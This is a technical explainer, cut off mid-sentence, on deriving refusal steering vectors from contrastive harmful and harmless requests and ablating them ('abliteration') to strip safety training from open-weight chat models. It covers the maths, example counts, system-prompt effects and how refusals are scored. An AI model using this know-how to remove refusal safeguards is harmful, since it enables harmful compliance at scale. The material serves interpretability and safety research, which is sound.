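# How many contrastive examples it takes to derive a harmful steering vector

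## Steering vectors and where they come from

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a language model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal state, or removes it, while the model runs. The prompt and the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same. A vector can make the model talk about weddings whatever the question, or change how much it flatters its user. Some vectors undo the safety training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction governed this refusal in each of the 13 chat models they examined. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased the direction, and refused even harmless ones when they added it.

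A steering vector usually comes from contrastive examples, two sets of inputs that differ in one property. A researcher runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, then compares the model's internal states on the two sets. A small number of examples can be enough. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, and no one controls access to their internal states.

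### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has twelve layers, and larger models have several dozen. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small conventional neural network. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun "it" refers to. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately.

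Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds the result. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer does this:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the tokens before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

A token's residual stream is the sum of its embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

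A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. If an experimenter adds a vector at a middle layer, later layers can therefore use it just as they use the outputs of earlier layers.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that it has no privileged axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself. To find a concept in the stream, one has to look for a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of all the coordinates.

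### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. If it is right, an activation lies further along the "French" direction when the text is French and further along the "sentiment" direction when the text is cheerful. Activations are the numbers inside a running network, and below the term always means a token's residual-stream vector at some layer. The best-known forerunner of the hypothesis is a 2013 finding by Mikolov and others that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed step led from male words to female ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 612 papers that use the hypothesis's name by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023.

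A model presumably handles far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts cannot all have perpendicular directions. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of *nearly* perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to represent many more features than they have dimensions. Each activation is a sum of the few features active at that time, and their directions barely interfere with each other.

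This is still a hypothesis, and its strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a single direction, looks false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the whole weekly cycle.

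Engels and colleagues thought that positions between two days on the circle stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states arranged in a ring with almost nothing between them. Mentioning a clock time moved an activation by about 6 degrees at most, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. Steering a model along a smooth path through activation space can therefore take it through points that represent nothing.

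Lee and colleagues object that nothing can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that *some* features are directions, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". They want each claim to name one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, on one dataset. An example in their survey shows why this precision matters. Researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that detect only directions) on a small model that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes were 62 to 75 percent accurate at classifying a stone as black or white, but 99 percent accurate at classifying it as "mine" or "yours". The model did represent the stones linearly, but by owner rather than by color.

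Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that the literature tends to conflate: that a feature can be read from an activation, and that the model uses the feature to produce its output. Steering requires the second, because a probe that detects harmful requests perfectly might be reading something that the rest of the network ignores, in which case changing it would do nothing. Arditi and colleagues tested use directly by changing the activations and observing the models' behavior, so the case for a refusal direction does not rest on the general hypothesis. Many other steering papers assume the hypothesis. The theory supports their work less than these researchers suppose, because the proofs that Lee and colleagues review apply only to a network's last layer, and steering mostly happens in the middle layers.

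### From examples to a direction

Suppose the model has run on n harmful and m harmless requests, and that h₁ … hₙ and b₁ … bₘ are the activations recorded at one layer and one token position (choosing these well takes some experiment). The difference of means is

r = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m

The vector r points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the same direction but a length of 1.

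Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Here are invented activations for three harmful requests and three harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (10, 5) | (7, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 7) | (1, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Pair 3 | (3, 6) | (1, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Mean | (6, 6) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |

The difference of means is r = (6, 6) − (3, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The last column gives the same r because, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference of the two averages. Careful pairing therefore affects r only by changing which examples are included.

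Any average difference between the two sets ends up in r, whether or not it relates to harm. If the harmful requests also happen to be longer, r will partly encode length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for building contrastive prompts automatically, starts from this problem and lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common confounds.

### Adding a vector, removing a direction

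Activation addition takes a steering vector v and a number α, the strength, and replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + αv

If v = r = (3, 4) and the harmless activation is (7, 1), then α = 1 gives (10, 5). In the table, this is the activation of a harmful request, and the later layers will treat it as one. With α = 0.5 the result is (8.5, 3), halfway between the harmless and harmful activations. A negative α moves the activation away from "harmful". Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer it came from, for every token.

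Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, however far along the direction it already lies. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the main limitations of the method, since the outcome depends on the context as well as on α. In the toy example, the component of x along r̂ is the dot product r̂ · x, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 for (10, 5) and 1.4 for (1, 1). Subtracting r lowers both components by 5. The first drops to a middling 5 and the second to −3.6, lower than any activation in the table.

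Directional ablation removes whatever amount is there:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The activation (10, 5) has a component of 10 along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3). The harmless activation (7, 1) has a component of 5, so ablation subtracts (3, 4) and also leaves (4, −3). The two activations differed only along r̂, so ablation makes them identical, and later layers can't respond to them differently. Ablation doesn't change anything perpendicular to r̂. If the harmful–harmless signal that triggers refusal lies along r̂, ablation removes it.

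Ablating the component at only one layer would let later layers write it back in. Arditi and colleagues therefore ablate it at every layer and for every token, after both the attention and the MLP.

Ablation also sets the component along r̂ to zero, whereas the harmless requests in the table average 3.4. Experiments would be needed to tell how much this gap matters.

### Writing the ablation into the weights

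Intercepting every activation is a nuisance, and there is a permanent alternative. The residual stream is a sum, and everything in the sum comes from a known list of matrices: the embedding matrix and the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts. Each matrix writes a weighted sum of its own columns. If no column has a component along r̂, no combination of columns has one either. So the edit removes the component from every column of every such matrix W, along with any constant terms that the layers add:

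W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from a matrix with columns (10, 5) and (7, 1) turns both columns into (4, −3). For any input, the output is then a multiple of (4, −3), which has no component along the removed direction because 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalization and prove that it is equivalent to ablating the direction at every step while the model runs. Outside the research literature, it is usually called abliteration.

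Deriving a steering vector requires reading the model's activations, using it requires changing them, and abliteration requires rewriting the model's parameters. A company that offers a model through a chat service can do all three, but the service's users can't do any of them. With an open-weight model, anyone can do all three. An abliterated copy is also an ordinary set of weights, so people can run it without understanding how abliteration works.

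### Three ways to obtain a vector

The difference-of-means method averages activation differences over a whole dataset. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds the vector from matched pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and once with the letter that shows its opposite. Because only the letter changes, the subtraction cancels most of the rest of the prompt, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise.

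In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and scale the result. With no other pairs to average over, every difference between the two prompts goes into the vector, wanted or not. In the toy table, using only pair 2 gives (4, 3) instead of (3, 4). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.96, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

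A steering vector can be optimised by gradient descent. Starting from a random vector, one repeatedly adds it to the model's activations, measures the probability of the desired output, and adjusts the vector to raise that probability, while the model's parameters stay frozen. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) optimised a separate vector for each target sentence. Later methods train a single vector on many labelled examples, and *COLD-Steer* (2026) is an attempt to avoid the labelling and tuning this requires.

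*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) puts several variants of the first approach into common notation. Some researchers use the direction along which the paired differences vary most (their first principal component), while others train a classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the vector. Both variants use the same contrastive examples.

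Gradient descent differs more fundamentally from averaging and subtraction. It needs no contrasting examples, only a target output, and searches for a vector that makes the model produce that output. Averaging and subtraction measure how the model's activations already differ between two kinds of text, which takes a run of the model on each example and some arithmetic. They don't use the model's output, so one finds out only afterwards whether the vector changes behaviour.

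## What it means for examples to suffice

Averaging and subtraction always produce a vector, whether they start from two examples or two thousand. A claim that some number of examples suffices therefore depends on what the vector has to do. It can mean any of these:

- Redrawing the examples from the same source would give nearly the same vector.
- The vector changes the model's behaviour on the examples that produced it.
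- The vector changes behaviour on requests that played no part in producing it.
- The answers to those new requests are harmful and competent, so that someone could act on them.

A vector can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Suppose a researcher derives a vector from 20 harmful requests, all commands about fraud, and 20 harmless requests, all questions. She draws another 20 of each from the same two collections and gets almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. But the harmful and harmless requests differ in grammar as consistently as they differ in harm. If the vector mostly encodes grammar, erasing it changes little, and the model still refuses harmful requests. Drawing 2,000 examples from the same collections would only give her a more precise estimate of the same useless vector.

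So she rewrites the harmless requests as commands and derives a new vector, again from 20 of each. With this one erased, the model answers all 20 fraud requests. She then tries 100 requests about other crimes and the model refuses 60 of them, perhaps because it recognises those crimes partly along other directions. She derives the vector again, replacing the fraud requests with 20 that cover many topics, and the model refuses only 5 of 100 new requests. Of the other 95 answers, 30 lecture the user or dodge the question, 25 are too vague or wrong to be useful, and 40 would help a criminal.

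She averaged the model's activations over 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests every time. Whether that was enough depended on which requests she chose and how far she tested the vector.

### Stability and effect

Stability is the easiest property to measure, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured it on Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 behaviours and personality traits. For each one, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 matched pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawn 25 times at each size. Most behaviours reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, so the number of pairs needed depends on the similarity required.

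The comparison also overstates how closely the subsets match the reference, because each subset is part of the 500 pairs behind its reference. If the pairs' differences were only independent noise, with no shared direction, a subset of n pairs would have a cosine similarity of about √(n/500) with the reference, which is 0.55 for 150 pairs. Braun's values are far above that, so most of these behaviours do have a shared direction. But if each difference is a shared direction plus independent noise, a similarity of 0.95 with the reference means that two separate samples of 150 pairs would have a similarity of only about 0.86 with each other.

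None of this involves the model's behaviour, which Braun tested on 500 other prompts for each trait. Some traits responded well to steering and others hardly at all. In the least steerable group, the differences within pairs pointed in scattered directions, some at right angles to their average. Vectors for these traits also needed more pairs to settle, so slow settling is a warning sign that a vector may steer poorly. It is only a warning sign because any average settles eventually, whether or not it steers the model.

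Instability doesn't prove that a vector fails, either. Braun built vectors for the same trait from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. A researcher who redrew the examples in a new format would therefore find the vector unstable even though it worked.

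Whether a sample is large enough also depends on the steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested vectors built from different numbers of contrastive examples at strengths from 1 to 10, on traits such as a vegan persona. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths. Vectors from many examples kept improving as the strength rose, and text quality collapsed only at higher strengths. A small sample may therefore look sufficient at a low strength but fail at a high one. Full directional ablation avoids this ambiguity because it has no strength to set.

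### New requests

A steering vector's performance on the examples used to derive it shows little about whether there were enough of them, because the vector already reflects those examples. A better test uses new requests, which can be new draws from the same collection, requests from another collection, or requests in another language.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on harmless target concepts, and measured several of these properties separately. One score measures how much of a method's improvement remains with less training data, another how much the result varies between training sets of the same size, and a third how much of the effect carries over from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often carried over to the other languages, but the side effects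 grew, mainly because the answers became less relevant and less fluent. If refusal behaves like these concepts, a vector derived from English requests might still stop refusals in Korean, but with worse answers than in English.

The score for smaller training sets is relative to what the same method achieves with all its data, so a method that hardly works with either the full set or a tenth of it can still score well.

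Test requests that are supposed to be new sometimes aren't, because public collections of harmful prompts contain prompts copied from one another. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested edited models on 972 harmful prompts and found that 44 were exact or near matches for prompts in the dataset that had supplied the contrastive examples. Young reported results with and without the 44. Arditi and colleagues filtered out such overlaps beforehand and took most of their test requests from collections they hadn't used to derive the vector.

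### One vector, two system prompts

A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It can decide whether a vector seems to work. Arditi and colleagues edited each model's weights with its one refusal direction and put 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to the result. They reported the attack success rate, the share of requests whose answer a classifier counts as harmful compliance, with the model's default system prompt and without it:

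| Edited model | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Both columns use the same vector, derived from the same examples. If "sufficient" means that at least half the requests succeed, the examples suffice for Llama-2 7B without its system prompt but fall well short with it.

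Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit removes the model's own tendency to refuse but leaves its ability to follow instructions. Llama-2's default system prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and the edited model mostly obeys. Qwen's default is one sentence about being a helpful assistant, which doesn't tell it to refuse anything. They call this explanation speculation, and the results would also fit if the system prompt triggered refusal along directions that the edit didn't remove. If the first explanation is right, no number of harmful and harmless requests will yield a refusal direction that gets past the system prompt.

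Which column is relevant depends on whether users can change the prompt. HarmBench requires the default prompt, which makes models comparable and suits a service whose users can't change it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the prompt out, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for open-weight models. Young gave every model the same short "helpful assistant" prompt, so those results are also closer to the right-hand column.

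### Keywords and judges

Researchers commonly use two methods to decide whether an answer is a refusal. The simpler one is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The other is to give the answer to a second language model trained as a judge. Arditi and colleagues used both, with a dozen phrases and Llama Guard 2, which classifies text as safe or unsafe.

The phrase search and Llama Guard 2 measure different things, so their results can differ. An edited Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, used no refusal phrase and explained that it is round. An edited Gemma 7B answered a dangerous request with harmless nonsense. The phrase search counts both answers as compliance, while Llama Guard 2 classifies both as safe. The phrase search can also miss compliance, as when an edited Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal and then helped anyway. On Llama-3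 8B, ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95 to 1 percent, but Llama Guard 2 still classified 15 percent of the answers as safe. At least 14 percent of the answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe.

Young compared phrase matching with a judge on a much larger scale, while testing whether newer models resist abliteration better. This judge, WildGuard, classifies whether an answer is a refusal, so here both methods were meant to measure the same thing. Across 42 edited models and about 41,000 answers of up to 512 tokens, a list of 33 phrases counted 39.9 percent as refusals and WildGuard counted 31.5 percent. The phrase list alone flagged 7,503 answers and WildGuard alone flagged 4,059, so the two methods gave different results on 28 percent of all answers. Many of these differences cancelled out in the totals, which are only 8.4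 points apart.

Much of the gap comes from long answers. An edited model often complies but adds a warning or disclaimer that contains a listed phrase. The phrase list gave a refusal rate 17.7 points higher than WildGuard's among answers that reached the 512-token limit, but 1.2 points lower among answers that ended on their own. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the average gap fell to 0.5 points. For individual models, though, the two methods still differed by 7 points on average, with either one giving the higher rate. The answers that only WildGuard flagged are presumably refusals worded differently from the listed phrases, and no fixed list could cover every wording.

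The phrase list and WildGuard disagree more on edited models than on the originals. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 on the original models and 0.39 on the edited ones. WildGuard and a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed at 0.82 on the edited models. This is some reason to trust the judges more than the phrase list, but judges with similar training can make the same mistakes, and Young had no human labels to check them against. The best outside evidence Young cites is Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025), *SORRY-Bench*, where agreement with human labels was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judges fine-tuned for the task. That favours judge models, although nobody has validated WildGuard on the output of edited models.

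A researcher who adds examples until the refusal count drops below a threshold will therefore stop at a different number of examples depending on how refusals are counted, and can't predict from the counting method alone whether that number will be too high or too low.

### Compliance and competence

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In Young's four main model pairs, the HarmBench classifier judged harmful only 75.1 percent of the edited models' answers that WildGuard hadn't labelled refusals. Gibberish explains little of the remaining quarter, since empty or endlessly repetitive answers made up at most 0.6 percent for any of these models. Across all 42 edited models, about two thirds of the non-refusals hit the length limit, so they were judged without their endings.

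Even a harmful answer can be wrong. Classifiers like HarmBench's look for harmful compliance, and few studies pay experts to check whether the instructions would work. Young cites three that measured competence in other ways:

- David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, removed a single vector and raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.
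- Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, found that abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but how often they succeeded depended on the size of the model.
- Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless topics with checkable answers and then broke the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 92 percent, depending on the jailbreak.

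Removing a refusal direction can expose or damage knowledge the model already has, but it can't add any. Arditi and colleagues checked for damage with standard benchmarks and found an average loss of less than 1 percent on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where every edited model did worse. The edited models still answered school mathematics and general-knowledge questions about as well as before. These results are weak evidence of how well the models answer harmful requests. The quality of those answers depends mostly on the model, so past some point more contrastive examples can't improve it.

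### Examples outside the average

Studies usually report how many examples went into the average, but the full procedure often uses more. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, which gave them a candidate vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction token (the fixed markup tokens that the chat template places between the user's request and the reply). A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. To choose one, they used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests. The chosen vector had to suppress refusal when removed, cause refusal when added, and leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. To score the candidates, they also had to know the words each model usually begins a refusal with, which requires looking at its output.

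The extra requests are a small addition in this design, but they would be most of the data in a study that averaged five harmful and five harmless requests and then used the same 64 to choose among the candidate vectors. That study's vector would depend on 74 requests, so the claim that ten examples suffice would be true only of the averaging step.

Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose all 160 candidates really leave the model refusing 20 percent of harmful requests, and the researcher tests each on 32 requests. On average, a candidate will produce six or seven refusals. But if the candidates' errors are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will produce no more than one refusal, or 3 percent. To measure the winner's real refusal rate, the researcher needs requests that played no part in the choice, which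 Arditi and colleagues kept aside.

An automated search increases the hidden share. For each method and model, Young's tool used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to derive the edit, then tried 100 variants of it. It scored each variant by searching for refusal phrases in the model's answers to 100 further harmful prompts and measuring how much the model's responses to 100 harmless ones had changed. A single search therefore produced 10,000 short answers to harmful prompts. The method that scored best on those prompts also did best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons, so the scores were an unreliable guide to the final test.

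The search also adds noise. Young repeated ten searches on two small models with the same prompts and a different random seed. In all ten cases the refusal rate on held-out prompts changed significantly, by 9.4 points in the median case and 25.2 at most. If refusals fall by 8 points when a study of this kind doubles the number of examples, random variation in the search could account for the whole drop.

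Hidden examples, such as those used to choose a steering strength, can also make a small sample look worse. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using vectors from the full training data and the whole English evaluation set, which they admit may make the results somewhat optimistic. They kept that strength when they cut the training data, so a vector from a few pairs benefited from a setting tuned on many more examples. But if *What Can We Actually Steer?* is right that small samples work best at lower strengths, the setting was also too strong for that vector. These two biases push in opposite directions, and the size of the training set alone doesn't show which was larger.

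## Why averaging a few differences can find a direction

A harmful request differs from a harmless one in topic, wording and length as well as in harmfulness, and all of these differences affect the activations. If harmfulness shifts the activations in the same direction in every pair of requests, while the other differences shift them in a different direction each time, averaging over pairs keeps the shift from harmfulness and cancels most of the rest. How many pairs this takes depends on how large the other shifts are compared with the one from harmfulness.

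### Signal and noise

Match each harmful request with a harmless one, in any order, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. Suppose that

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ

The signal μ is the same for every pair. The noise εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i, and it averages to zero over all the pairs one could draw. The difference of means from n pairs is then

r = μ + (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n

Let σ² be the average squared length of a noise vector, which equals the variance of the noise summed over all the coordinates. If the pairs are independent, the sum ε₁ + … + εₙ has an average squared length of nσ², because the noise in one pair neither reinforces nor opposes the noise in another on average. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared length by n², so the averaged noise has an average squared length of σ²/n, while μ stays the same.

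In a space with thousands of dimensions, the remaining noise is usually almost perpendicular to μ. The two therefore form the short sides of a right triangle whose longest side is r, and the cosine of the angle between r and μ is the length of μ divided by the length of r:

cosine ≈ |μ| / √(|μ|² + σ²/n) = 1/√(1 + ρ/n), where ρ = σ²/|μ|²

So ρ measures the noise in a single pair relative to the signal. In the toy table, which is much less noisy than real activations, pair 2's difference (4, 3) is the signal (3, 4) plus noise of (1, −1). The squared length is 2 for the noise and 25 for the signal, so the formula gives 1/√(1 + 2/25) = 0.96 for this pair, which matches the direct calculation.

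A concept activation vector, which is closely related to a steering vector, separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from N randomly chosen examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its variance falls as 1/N. Their proofs cover the difference of means and several kinds of trained classifier, and their experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data roughly agree. However, they kept the concept examples fixed and added only random ones, so the noise from the concept examples never shrank. Likewise, if a researcher has ten harmful requests and adds only harmless ones, the noise from the harmful requests remains.

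The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula and matters only through ρ. Adding a thousand coordinates in which the activations never vary would change nothing, while adding a thousand noisy ones would raise σ², so the researcher would need more pairs unless those coordinates also carried some of the signal. A model with a wider residual stream therefore doesn't necessarily require more examples.

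### A worked example

This example uses ρ = 31, and its figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a study. The formula implies roughly that value for a behaviour that only just reached a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs in Braun's comparison, where most behaviours did better. One pair then gives a cosine of about 0.18 with the true direction, 10 pairs give 0.49, 32 give 0.71 and 128 give 0.90. Progress slows after that, with 0.95 taking about 290 pairs and 0.99 about 1,500.

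A single pair's cosine of 0.18 with μ is about eleven times the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016. If the noise spreads evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, its typical size in any one of them is √(31/4096), or about 9 percent of the length of μ, so one pair measures the component along μ quite accurately. The cosine is still low because similarly small errors in the other 4,095 directions combine into an error 5.6 times as long as μ. Averaging only has to shrink those errors, not pick out μ from thousands of candidates. In real models the noise is larger in some directions than in others, so the result of a small sample is less predictable than these figures suggest.

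Extra harmless requests help only up to a point. If harmful and harmless requests are equally noisy, 10 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests give a cosine of 0.62, about the same as 20 of each. An unlimited supply of harmless requests would raise the cosine only to 0.63.

Nobody can observe μ, but a researcher can still estimate a vector's cosine with it. Two vectors computed from separate samples of n pairs have a cosine with each other of about 1/(1 + ρ/n), which is the square of each vector's cosine with μ. A researcher with 64 pairs can therefore compute a vector from each half and take the square root of their cosine. If ρ = 31, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.51 with each other, so each would have a cosine of about 0.71 with μ.

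### From cosine to effect

Suppose that the later layers respond to harm along μ, and a researcher ablates an estimate whose cosine with μ is c. An activation with a component a along μ has a component ca along the estimate. Removing ca lowers the component along μ by c²a, which leaves (1 − c²)a. In the toy example, ablating pair 2's direction, with c = 0.96, leaves about 8 percent of the signal. With n pairs, the share left is ρ/(n + ρ). Repeating the ablation doesn't help, because the first pass has already removed everything along the estimate.

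Addition works differently, because the researcher can choose the strength. A push along the estimate moves the activation along μ by only c times its length, so a push 1/c times as long produces the full intended shift. The cost is a shift in directions unrelated to μ, which is √(ρ/n) times as large as the intended one. For ρ = 31, this gives:

| Pairs | Cosine with μ | Signal left after ablation | Strength needed for the full shift | Off-target shift, relative to the intended one |
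|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 97% | 5.7× | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 76% | 2.0× | 1.8 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 49% | 1.4× | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.90 | 19% | 1.1× | 0.5 |

With ten pairs, ablation leaves three quarters of the signal with no way to compensate, while addition can still produce the full shift at twice the strength. Adding the difference of means without rescaling it gives this extra strength automatically, because the noise makes r longer than μ by a factor of about 1/c.

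This would explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths. Raising the strength increases the off-target shift in proportion, and vectors from few examples have more of that shift to begin with.

The share of signal left doesn't determine how often a model still refuses. If ρ were 31 for refusal, the 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues averaged would leave 19 percent of the signal, yet ablation mostly stopped the refusals. Either ρ is lower for refusal or a model stops refusing well before the signal is gone. A refusal rate is also a count of yes-or-no outcomes, and such counts can be erratic. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that a score that counts the inputs on which a concept has a positive influence may keep varying between samples however many random examples are added, because some inputs have no sensitivity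 to the concept and can be counted either way.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how a direction's steering effect depends on its cosine with the mean difference. They steered three chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, towards truthful answers and towards positive sentiment. For each model and concept, they built a series of directions ranging from a good detector of the concept to the mean difference. They compared these directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. If only the component along the mean difference matters, a direction's effect should be proportional to its cosine with the mean difference times the steering strength that the side-effect limit allows.

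The measured effects rose and fell along the series much as this rule predicts, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations. The rule predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Some intermediate directions steered sentiment in Llama and Qwen better than predicted (1.51 times the effect of the mean difference in Qwen, compared with a predicted 1.19), and its predictions for Gemma were all too low.

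The results also show that extra strength can make up for only a little misalignment. The directions nearest the detector end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so they needed two to four times the strength to match it, but the limit allowed only 1.3 to 1.5 times. For small pushes, side effects grow with roughly the square of the strength, so doubling the strength to make up for a ten-pair sample would roughly quadruple them. However, these directions deviate from the mean difference systematically, and random sampling error might disrupt a model more or less than they do.

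### Errors that averaging keeps

The formula assumes that the noise is independent from pair to pair. Ten requests written from one template share much of their noise, so averaging them reduces it less than averaging ten independent requests would. Copying between public collections of harmful prompts has the same effect.

A difference that every pair shares is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Adding a constant error b to the model gives

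dᵢ = μ + b + εᵢ

If b is perpendicular to μ, the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + β + ρ/n), where β is the squared length of b divided by that of μ. No matter how many pairs are averaged, the cosine can't exceed 0.89 when b is half as long as μ, or 0.71 when the two are equally long. In the earlier example of commands about fraud and harmless questions, b was the difference in grammar and was presumably much longer than μ.

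Splitting the examples in half can't reveal b, because both halves contain it. A better check is to derive the vector again from examples that someone else collected in a different way. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues showing that vectors for the same concept could have a low cosine similarity when learned from different datasets, so this kind of error is sometimes large.

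A different approach is to clean the activations before deriving the vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. This is meant to keep what is relevant to the concept and remove noise. The cleaned vectors steered models towards difficult, high-level concepts more successfully than the ordinary ones. So noise in the examples weakened the ordinary vectors, though the comparison doesn't separate random noise from errors the examples share.

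### More than one direction

The formula also assumes that the signal has the same direction in every pair. Suppose half of the harmful requests shift the activation along one direction and the other half shift it equally far along a perpendicular one. The average lies midway between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so ablating it leaves half of the signal on every request. If the requests are split evenly among five perpendicular directions, ablation leaves 80 percent. More examples only bring the estimate closer to the average direction.

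*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes the view that several concepts together contribute to the difference between any two activations. Each concept has a part along the difference and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts vary from sample to sample. On this view, a vector estimated from many samples typically deviates from the ideal direction for any single sample.

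*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits mean differences into several component directions and scores how consistently each one picks out a single concept. The components usually scored higher than the mean difference, which typically reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. But at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on a dataset about harmful content, the mean difference scored higher than the average component because it had narrowed to cyberattacks. A researcher could mistake this consistency for a clean general direction for harm. Some behaviours may have no single direction.

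### Why the mean does better than the alternatives

Im and Li proved that the mean difference is optimal in a specific sense. Take pairs of activations h⁺ and h⁻, where h⁺ shows the behaviour and h⁻ doesn't, and look for the single vector v that makes the average of

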